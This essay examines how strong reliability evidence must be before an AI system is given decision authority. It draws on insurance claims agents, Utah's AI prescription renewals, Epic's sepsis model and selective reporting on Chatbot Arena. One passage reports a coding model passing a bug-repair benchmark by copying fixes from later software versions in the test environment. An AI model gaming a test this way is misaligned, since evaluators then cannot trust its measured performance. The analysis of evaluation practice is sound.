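# How Strong the Evidence Must Be Before an AI System Is Given Decisions: Reported, Audited and Regulator-Verified Reliability

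## What it means to let evidence decide an AI system's authority

Delegation is letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. Companies and public bodies already do this in finance, health care and insurance. Whoever delegates relies on evidence that the system is reliable, which may come from the developer, an outside auditor, or a public authority that has run its own test. The practical problem is deciding how much authority each kind of evidence can justify.

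In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo, an AI system in Australia that handles claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the work is split among seven AI agents (programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own). One checks that the policy covers the loss, another looks for a matching storm in the weather data, and others check for fraud and calculate the payout. The last agent writes a summary. The agents finish in under five minutes, and an employee then decides whether to pay, because Allianz does not allow automatic payouts in Nemo. Allianz gives AI more authority in German pet insurance, where 49.7% of claims were fully automated in 2025 and uncertain cases went to human experts, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

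### Five levels of authority

The two Allianz systems have different levels of authority, meaning how much a system may do before a person looks at the case, or without anyone looking at it.

| Level of authority | What a claims agent does | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends paying or refusing | Before the decision, which the person makes |
| Act after approval | Prepares the decision and carries it out once an employee agrees | Before every decision takes effect |
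| Act, every case reviewed | Pays or refuses at once | After every decision |
| Act, a sample reviewed | Pays or refuses at once | After some decisions |
| Act alone | Pays or refuses at once | Only if someone complains or something breaks |

Nemo acts after approval. The German automation belongs in one of the three lower rows, depending on how many settled claims staff review afterwards. The biggest step in the table is from approval to later review, because from there on a mistake reaches the customer before any employee sees it.

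An AI system's formal level of authority can differ from its level in practice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) counts it as delegation whenever a user leaves an AI's output unrevised. By that definition, an employee who approves four hundred claims a day without opening them has already handed those decisions to the AI.

A system's capability does not determine which of these levels it is given. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and argue that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action, while a weaker one may run unsupervised on a narrow, simple task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organisation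 is willing to assume. Two insurers could therefore be right to give the same agent different levels of autonomy.

There is some disagreement over whether accountability moves with authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including the transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. That goes too far for insurance claims, because a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses has a contract with the insurer and can enforce it only against the insurer. *Separating Capability from Permission* instead leaves accountability with the organisation that delegates.

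One could also do without steps. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a weight α between 0 and 1:

executed decision = α × (the AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (the recommendation of an independently validated process)

At α = 0 the organisation ignores the AI, at α = 1 it follows the AI entirely, and α changes as evidence comes in. This method suits decisions about quantities, such as the size of an investment, and Dixon tested it in simulations and on replayed market data. An insurer could use it to set the amount of a payout, but hardly to decide whether a claim is fraudulent. For yes-or-no decisions, the five levels are easier to use and check.

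### Three files for one decision

Suppose another insurer runs a similar agent whose decisions need staff approval, and now wants it to settle food claims immediately, with staff reviewing a sample. The insurer has decided that the agent may get at most one claim in a hundred wrong. It has three files to consider (the figures are invented).

In the vendor's file, the agent got 60 of 10,000 past claims wrong. The vendor chose the claims, ran the test and counted the errors. This is reported evidence, meaning results that a developer or operator produces and publishes with no outside check of how it obtained them. Allianz's 49.7% is also reported evidence, but that doesn't suggest it is false.

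The auditor's file comes from a firm that the vendor paid. The firm had non-public access to the agent and its logs, reran 1,000 claims and found 7 errors. Audited evidence means results that a separate organisation has produced or checked using such access. Audits vary widely in depth, and a good one includes a grade for how much the auditor accepted without checking.

The regulator's evidence is limited. An official ran 60 claims from the authority's own records through the agent and found no errors. Evidence is regulator-verified when a public authority has itself tested, reanalysed or inspected the results. Outsiders can easily confuse this with a regulator merely receiving them. In August 2026 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, gave an update on a set of questions for examining how insurers use AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators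 Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the association's working group had dropped the name "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" to reduce confusion about the document's purpose. The document gives regulators a common way to gather evidence, and it is neither a certification nor a rating. An insurer that has answered the questions has supplied evidence to a regulator, but its answers are not a regulator's finding that the AI works.

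### How much the results show, and whether they are true

People who ask which of these files is "stronger" tend to merge two questions. The first is how much the results would show if they were true exactly as stated. The vendor's 10,000 claims would show far more than the regulator's 60, because 60 correct decisions out of 60 are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 5%. The second is how likely the results are to be true as stated. The regulator's results are more likely to be true, because the vendor may have left out difficult claims, or tuned the agent on the claims it then tested, and its file would look the same.

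Intelligence services have long judged the reliability of a source separately from the accuracy of its information. NATO analysts give each item a letter for the first and a separate mark for the second, so that a trusted source does not lend credit to a doubtful report. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) gives a related example of two organisations that state the same confidence in similar AI systems. One organisation's confidence matches how often it turns out to be right and the other's is too high, but nobody could tell which is which from their statements alone. The paper counts evidence as verifiable if an independent party can audit it and reproduce the analysis, and a developer's own attestation does not meet that test.

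Some arithmetic shows why both questions have to limit authority. Suppose every agent of this kind is either good, getting 0.5% of claims wrong, or bad, getting 3% wrong. Before opening any files, the insurer estimates a 40% chance that its agent is bad.

Take the vendor's file. A bad agent would have made about 300 errors in 10,000 claims, so 60 errors, if true, all but rule it out. But say the insurer sees only a 70% chance that the figures are true as stated. In the remaining 30% the file tells it nothing, and the old doubt stands:

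chance of a bad agent = 0.70 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

The vendor could test a million more claims in the same way and the result would still be 12%, because all of the remaining doubt is about the vendor. Even 12% is generous to the vendor, because a company that misstates its results is more likely than average to have something to hide. The doubt in those cases should probably be above 40%.

With the regulator's file the insurer has no reason to question the result, only its size. A bad agent gets 60 claims in a row right with probability 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%. For a good agent the figure is 0.995⁶⁰, or 74%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

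chance of a bad agent = (0.40 × 0.16) ÷ (0.40 × 0.16 + 0.60 × 0.74) = 13%

The largest and smallest files leave almost the same doubt, but to reduce it the regulator needs more claims, while the vendor needs somebody to check its test. If the auditor's access is good enough for the insurer to be 95% sure of the figures, the doubt after the audit is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%, with a tenth of the vendor's claims.

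An agent's stated confidence should carry little weight in deciding its authority. Dixon makes this a design principle, arguing that trust should depend mainly on externally validated evidence and that a system's self-reported confidence is another output to be wary of.

### False acceptance, false refusal and the burden of proof

Whether 2% or 12% is low enough depends on what a mistake costs, and there are two mistakes to make. False acceptance is trusting an unreliable system. False refusal is holding back a reliable one. Let q be the chance that the agent is bad, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false refusal. Delegating then has an expected cost of q × A, holding back has an expected cost of (1 − q) × R, and delegating is the better choice when

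q < R ÷ (A + R)

If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false refusal, the limit is 10%. The auditor's file passes, and the vendor's and the regulator's both fail. If the agent only prepares payments for an employee to approve, the employee will catch many of its errors, so a false acceptance may do only twice as much harm. The limit then rises to 33%, and the vendor's report is good enough. For claims on houses that have burned down, the ratio might be 99 to 1, which sets the limit at 1%, and none of the three files is good enough. These ratios are judgements that people will dispute, but an insurer that writes its ratio down can at least identify what the dispute is about.

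The formula adds up losses as if they all fell on one person. But a false acceptance first harms customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, then the insurer when the agent pays claims it should not, and everybody else through premiums. A false refusal harms the vendor, who loses a sale, as well as the insurer's staff and customers who wait. Allianz reports that Australian claims under 500 dollars took around seven days before Nemo and take less than one day with it, a real loss for anyone still in the old queue after a storm. Factory inspectors, who face the same two errors when they sample a batch of goods, call them consumer's risk and producer's risk, but the names fit badly here because consumers bear part of both.

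The two errors also differ in how visible they are. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused may complain, and a journalist may report it. A customer who waited a week because the insurer held back a sound agent will never know the wait was avoidable. An official who answers mainly for scandals will therefore lean towards rejecting an agent, and a vendor with a sales target towards accepting one, regardless of the evidence.

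When the evidence is inconclusive, the agent's authority depends on who bears the burden of proof. The agent stays at its present level if the vendor and the insurer must first show that it is reliable, but moves up if the people who object must first show that it is not. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for placing the burden on developers through safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence attached, that a system is safe. This shifts the work from finding failures after release to proving safety beforehand. The proposal concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, where a failure could do enormous damage, and the stakes in food claims are far lower. Access to evidence is still a reason to place the burden on the vendor, which has the logs and the test data while the customer has neither. Customers would therefore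 need a long time to prove a fault.

However, some evidence comes only from use, so an insurer that demanded full proof before any use would never get it. The lower levels of authority largely solve this problem, because an agent that works under approval builds a record on real claims while an employee still checks its decisions before they reach the customer. It therefore seems reasonable to require little evidence at first and more at each level.

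### What the public wants

The US polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. Its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model is safe, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose the AI developer Anthropic, and 56% did not feel familiar enough with the situation to answer. The wording of this question matters because respondents could not choose an independent evaluator, and because Anthropic and the government were then in a public dispute over the safety of a new model, as Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) explains. An earlier Gallup poll did include independent experts as an option. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that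 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random so that researchers can isolate each feature's effect. In December 2025 they showed nine pairs of hypothetical AI regulations to each of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals differed in aim (safety or innovation), level (national or international) and who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms). People preferred government rules to self-regulation by about 3 percentage points, much less than the 12 points by which they preferred safety to innovation. The preference for government held in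 China, Germany, the UK and the US. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms. For AI in the workplace, as distinct from policing and war, respondents across all seven countries combined had no clear preference.

All three surveys measure opinion. Verasight asked whom people trust, Gallup asked who should run the tests, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should write the rules. The answers help to predict which arrangements people will put up with, and a government that ignores them may run into trouble. But they don't strengthen the evidence that a system is reliable, whether that evidence is a regulator's test of 60 claims or a vendor's count of its own errors.

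## Stating the claim that the evidence has to support

The insurer in the example wanted an agent that gets at most one case in a hundred wrong, and all three of its files contain error counts. But nobody has yet defined an error. The vendor may have counted only refusals of valid claims, while the auditor also counted payouts that were five dollars too high. Until the insurer chooses a definition, it cannot compare the counts with each other or with its own limit.

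It needs a reliability claim, which is a statement that a named version of a system fails no more often than a stated rate, at a stated task, under stated conditions. Take an AI agent that renews prescriptions, whose vendor announces: "Our AI renews prescriptions as accurately as a doctor." Almost any test result would fit that sentence. A version that a test could prove false might run as follows (the figures are invented):

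> Version 3.2 of the agent renews prescriptions for up to 90 days for adults who ask online for one of 190 listed drugs that a clinician has already prescribed to them. This version includes a link to the pharmacy database, a check for drug interactions and a rule for passing doubtful requests to a physician. At most 5 in 1,000 of its renewals are mistakes, meaning the patient should have stopped the drug or changed the dose, and at most 1 in 1,000 could put the patient in hospital. It passes at most 20% of requests to a physician. Two physicians decide which renewals were mistakes, using the full medical record and without having seen the agent's decision. Judged the same way, the clinics that handle these requests today make mistakes at least as often.

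Serious mistakes have a separate limit because a single error rate would count a needless skin cream the same as a dangerous dose of a blood thinner. Referrals are limited because an agent could otherwise meet any error limit by renewing only the easiest prescriptions and referring the rest.

The version number has to cover everything that affects the decision. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) does this well for Doctorina, a medical AI product, by giving the product version (2.1.3), the exact state of the source code and the OpenAI model behind each agent. The four models include o3 for the agent that plays the doctor and GPT-5 for the one that writes the final recommendation. A hospital that knew only the name "Doctorina" could not tell whether the vendor had since replaced one of these models.

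The most disputed part of the claim is usually the comparator, meaning what the system is measured against. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that clinics often process ordinary renewals from a queue, where a covering clinician gives limited attention to recent test results or changes in the patient's condition. An agent that misses things a careful physician would catch may still do better than this process, but an agent that only matches a careless process is not safe. The claim above therefore contains both a fixed limit and a comparison with current practice. The comparison requires measuring current practice too, and the memorandum acknowledges that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited.

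### Evidence about something else

A careful test can still measure the wrong thing. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses several ways this happens.

The evidence may concern a different task than the one the AI will be given. AI can detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina with high accuracy, but that does not show that it can decide who needs referral or treatment at a particular clinic. The evidence may also come from a different population. Models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays performed differently from one hospital to the next, and there was evidence that they could use clues specific to a hospital.

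The evidence may also concern only the model, when the organisation will deploy a system that includes it. In an experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios, language models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people who used the models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group that used its ordinary resources. Some users left out information, some models misread what users told them, and users did not always follow good advice.

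If clinicians and an AI together improve care in a trial, the result supports using that combination but doesn't establish how the AI would perform alone, because the clinicians may have been catching its mistakes. This makes it harder to justify giving a system more authority, since its record at the lower level includes the work of the people who were checking it.

Finally, the test may measure only a proxy for the outcome. A trial may show that AI-written summaries save doctors time without showing that they are safe to rely on. Mukundan and colleagues cite an evaluation of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented material and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the reviewers judged the average potential harm to be low.

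### Agreement with a reviewer

One common stand-in is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a human reviewer endorses the system's decision. It is easy to collect because the reviewer is often there anyway, but agreeing with a physician is different from being right. As an invented example, suppose two agents and a physician each decide the same 1,000 renewal requests, yes or no, and the physician gets 50 wrong.

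| Of 1,000 requests | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and physician both right | 942 | 930 |
| Agent and physician both wrong | 48 | 10 |
| Only the agent wrong | 8 | 20 |
| Only the physician wrong | 2 | 40 |
| Agreement rate | 99% | 94% |
| Agent's failure rate | 5.6% | 3% |

Agent A agrees with the physician more often than Agent B does, but it makes nearly twice as many mistakes because it repeats almost all of the physician's mistakes.

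For yes-or-no decisions there is a simple rule. If the physician's failure rate is r, and the agent and physician disagree in a share d of cases, then

|r − d| ≤ agent's failure rate ≤ r + d

Agent A's failure rate must therefore lie between 4% and 6%, and Agent B's between 1% and 11%. High agreement means that the agent's failure rate is close to the physician's, whatever that is. This is useful if somebody has measured the physician's failure rate and found it low. If nobody has measured it, an agreement rate of 99% leaves the agent's failure rate almost as uncertain as before.

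### Doctronic's 99.2%

In December 2025 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the US company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Doctronic told state regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. According to Medical Economics (2026), Utah officials said this analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead.

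Doctronic wanted authority for a different task. Under the company's proposal in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI would issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, and would start no new treatment.

The 99.2% comes from Doctronic's own study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025). The patients had a median age of 39 and came to a virtual urgent-care service with complaints such as sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. The AI had to diagnose their current complaint and decide what to do about it, whereas in a renewal it has to notice whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, gave the example of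 blood thinners in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They are on the list of drugs the AI can renew, but can become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. The two patient populations may overlap more than the two tasks do, since 53% of the urgent-care patients had at least two chronic conditions.

The study's design also favoured agreement. Doctronic questioned each patient first, and the clinician received its notes before the video visit. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn clinicians towards the AI's view. A language model from OpenAI then rated the AI's and the clinician's treatment plans compatible in 496 of 500 cases, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. These ratings could be lenient. In one published case, the plans were counted as matching even though Doctronic listed a viral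 sore throat first and proposed antibiotics only if a test confirmed strep throat, while the clinician diagnosed strep throat and decided to treat it.

Researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, used a stricter rule when they compared another company's AI with physicians in 461 urgent-care visits. The American Council on Science and Health's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* explains that diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals all had to match exactly. The agreement rate was 56.8%, yet expert reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'. We therefore can't tell from the 99.2% and 56.8% figures which of the two systems is better.

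Doctronic's study openly states its main limitation, which is that the findings show "agreement, not accuracy". Nobody followed the patients to find out how they fared. Public descriptions of the figure were less careful. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to a state spokesperson, the AI's "prescription recommendations" had matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases. That wording made the figure sound like a result about prescribing, which was what Utah was authorising.

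Doctronic's best defence is that renewing a drug is easier than diagnosing a stranger, so a system that can handle urgent care should be able to handle renewals. Its proposal calls routine refills a lower-risk encounter and presents the pilot as a way to validate the AI on them. That is a fair argument for letting the AI start while physicians check every renewal, but not for removing the physicians, because the study did not test for the mistakes that matter in renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The first such data came five months into the pilot and showed that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

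### The Epic Sepsis Model

Unlike the evidence in Utah, the evidence for the Epic Sepsis Model concerned the right task, but it used a definition of success that did not suit the hospitals using the model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical-records software, built the model, which regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

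Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (JAMA Internal Medicine). They measured its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

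| | Epic's development and testing | Michigan validation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | More than 400,000 encounters at three health systems, 2013–2015 | 38,455 hospital stays at one health system, December 2018 to October 2019 |
| What counts as sepsis | Cases that hospitals billed as sepsis | Federal surveillance criteria, combined with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs |
| Timing | Sepsis begins when a clinician intervenes | Scores from after a clinician intervened do not count |
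| AUC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |

At Michigan, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert is most useful.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the gap between the two figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. Both figures can therefore be correct, but hospitals buy an alarm to detect sepsis before their staff suspect it, and Epic's figure did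 not measure that.

A later study of 77,000 Michigan patients found that the model performed worse when only its earlier predictions were counted. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included all its predictions. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on tests and treatments that clinicians had ordered because they already thought the patient might have sepsis.

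Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new model performed better than the old one at every site. The AUC was nearly as high (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

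Even so, these results do not show whether a given hospital should rely on the alerts. With the model set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's setting. The study was also not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

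The result still depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised model had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, depending on which of three established definitions was used. A vendor that chose the definition after seeing the results could pick the one with the highest AUC.

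Measured reliability also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area when they took the highest relevant score for each stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they judged predictions hour by hour, as clinicians receive them. Many hospitals mute further alerts for a while after the first to spare their staff, and when the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53. The study covered one hospital network that used the model without local tuning, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 from individual predictions with a tuned version. Still, the muting result is a good reason to test the whole system, because muting may have made the alarm nearly useless.

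### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that before an institution relies on an AI system for decisions that seriously affect people, it should write a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim behind the decision. The case has to establish three kinds of validity. Construct validity means the system measures what the institution says it measures, which was doubtful when Epic treated a billing code as sepsis. Internal validity means the study supports its conclusion in the setting where it took place. Doctronic's study had weak internal validity because the clinicians had seen the AI's notes. External validity means the conclusion also holds for the people and conditions in the place where the system will be used.

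The developer supplies evidence of what the system can do, the institution shows that this evidence applies to its own setting, and an assessor reaches one of four findings. The hiring example in the table comes from Mukundan and colleagues, and the other examples apply their scheme to the cases above.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | An employer reads a forecast that an applicant will soon leave as a sign of poor diligence |
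| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance | Doctronic's renewals at the start of the pilot |
| The evidence supports a bounded use | Rely on the system within those bounds and monitor it | The revised Epic model at a hospital that has tested it on its own patients |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend reliance, investigate and reconsider past decisions | The first Epic model at Michigan after the 2021 validation |

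The scheme lets an assessor narrow a system's use as well as approve or reject it. The assessor can allow fewer drugs or kinds of patient, or give the system less authority, for example by requiring a physician to approve every renewal. Mukundan and colleagues add that the software and staff procedures must enforce these limits, because a restriction that appears only in technical documents may change little.

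The scheme's weakness is that it leaves a lot to judgement. It sets no general accuracy threshold, so two assessors could read the same evidence and disagree about whether it is enough. Mukundan and colleagues accept that researchers still need to test whether assessors reach consistent conclusions and whether decisions improve.

### Narrow claims and general-purpose systems

This approach may be of little use for a general-purpose model, because people use it for thousands of different tasks and nobody can write and test a separate claim for each. Results from one task may also reveal little about performance on another. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford,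 says that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation at each step.

However, if results transfer poorly, a broad claim is harder to support than a narrow one, because it depends on that transfer. Organisations also rarely need a broad claim. A clinic that uses a general-purpose model to renew prescriptions needs evidence about renewals, whatever else the model can do. Mukundan and colleagues argue that in a bounded workflow, an institution may be able to say what mix of cases it expects, and so what cases a failure rate describes. In open-ended conversation it usually cannot, and an average benchmark score then guarantees nothing about the intended use.

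An organisation with thirty workflows needs thirty claims, which adds work. It can avoid some of that work by reusing the developer's evidence about the model and testing only what differs locally.

The objection is strongest against a personal assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and bank account. No one can list every decision it will face, so an overall failure rate would mean little. Its owner can still test it in particular scenarios and make claims about those. The owner can also set limits outside the model, such as having the bank block any transfer above $100 that lacks separate approval. A tester can check that limit without knowing what the assistant was trying to do. For consequential actions that neither the scenarios nor the limits cover, the assistant should ask the owner first.

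## Weighing what the developer reports about its own system

Once an organisation has stated its claim, the developer usually supplies the first and sometimes the only evidence for it. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers the technical reports of 40 downloadable language models, and only eight include a third-party test. The insurer in the earlier example thought there was a 70% chance that its vendor's figures were true as stated. But a vendor can make a bad agent look good using only true figures.

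### True figures that mislead

Suppose the insurer's agent is a bad one that got 300 of the 10,000 test claims wrong (these figures are also invented). The vendor decides that overpayments of less than $20 are too small to count, which removes 110 errors. It drops another 70 because the agent reached the right answer on a second attempt, and 60 more because weather data was missing and the agent was not at fault. That leaves 60 errors, or 0.6% instead of 3%. The vendor could defend each of these decisions, but an insurer that saw only the final count would not know about them.

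A developer can also leave out bad runs. AI agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so their scores vary. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one set-up on the same 95 tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and an average of 69.4%. A developer that published only the best run would overstate the average by 7.4 points. Some of the variation came from the grading, because a language model wrote new marking criteria for each run.

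Another way for a developer to improve its reported results is to choose the tests, or to enter a different system for each one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks (standard tests with fixed questions) to get better results. Developers can also tune a system to a test until it does well on that test and nowhere else.

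Sometimes a test contains the answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that a model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals at repairing software bugs because the test environment included later versions of the software, and the model copied the repairs from them. Its developer may not have known. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* argues more generally that exaggerated claims are not necessarily deliberate, since it is hard to know how well a model performs.

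### What a pass is worth

The value of a passed test depends on how much more often reliable systems pass it than unreliable ones. If a reliable system passes with probability 0.95 and an unreliable one with probability 0.10, the ratio is 9.5. An insurer that began with even odds should now think it 9.5 times as likely that the agent is reliable as that it is not:

chance of a reliable agent = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) = 90%

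Suppose the vendor instead runs the test ten times and reports only the best result. An unreliable agent fails all ten times with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so it passes at least once with probability 65%. A reliable agent is almost certain to pass at least once. The insurer receives the same report as before, but the report now raises the probability that the agent is reliable from 50% to only 1 ÷ (1 + 0.65), or 61%.

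| Tries the vendor may make | Chance that an unreliable agent passes at least once | Chance that the agent is reliable, after one reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% |

The table assumes that the tries are independent, so an unreliable agent that fails one try is no more or less likely to fail the next. This is roughly true if the vendor draws a fresh sample of claims for each try. If it reruns the same agent on the same claims, the second result will largely repeat the first, and ten tries may have little more effect than one. Ten variants of an agent tested on one set of claims fall between these cases, so 61% is probably too pessimistic for them.

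The insurer usually doesn't know how many tries there were. If it considers one try and ten tries equally likely, an unreliable agent has a 38% chance of passing at least once, and a reported pass raises the probability that the agent is reliable from 50% to 72%. Repeated testing does no harm if the vendor publishes every result. An unreliable agent would then pass about one test in ten and a reliable one nine or ten, so the insurer could easily tell them apart.

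### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, allowed some companies to make this kind of selection. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from pairwise contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They found an unannounced policy that let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only their preferred variant's score. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately from January to March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

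To measure this effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their models without telling the site that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was due to chance. A company that could publish the better score and withdraw the other would still have gained four places without improving its model. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but the live experiment is the better guide because they report simulated gains that are hard to reconcile (about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another).

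Companies that entered more variants also collected more of the visitors' questions, which they could use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited, so the model had mostly learned what Arena voters like.

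Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company's private variants, for example to three at a time.

### Developers' scores and independent reruns

Someone who distrusts a developer's score can run the test again. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from a research fellowship in AI safety, compares 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an outside evaluator tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. The size of this gap is uncertain. SPAR's *How We Built This* reports that language models did much of the matching and that an audit of the method found 27 problems.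 The same page describes an example with a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which contradicts the 5.0.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, found much less inflation. It compared published scores for one leading model from each of eight developers with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. None of the differences was statistically significant. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers themselves, and those were 1.1 points higher than Epoch's on average. Given Epoch's reported margins of error, the true average gap could be anything from about −1 to 3 points. Slight inflation is therefore possible, but inflation of 5 points on this test is very unlikely.

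Differences in set-up probably explain some of the larger gaps between published and rerun scores. *dQwen3.5* (2026) remeasured 18 scores that other teams had published and found a median difference of about two points, but two coding scores differed by roughly 13 because the original teams had generated or processed the answers differently. In 2024, Epoch AI averaged 55% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs of a Claude model that its developer had reported at 65%, and attributed the gap to settings.

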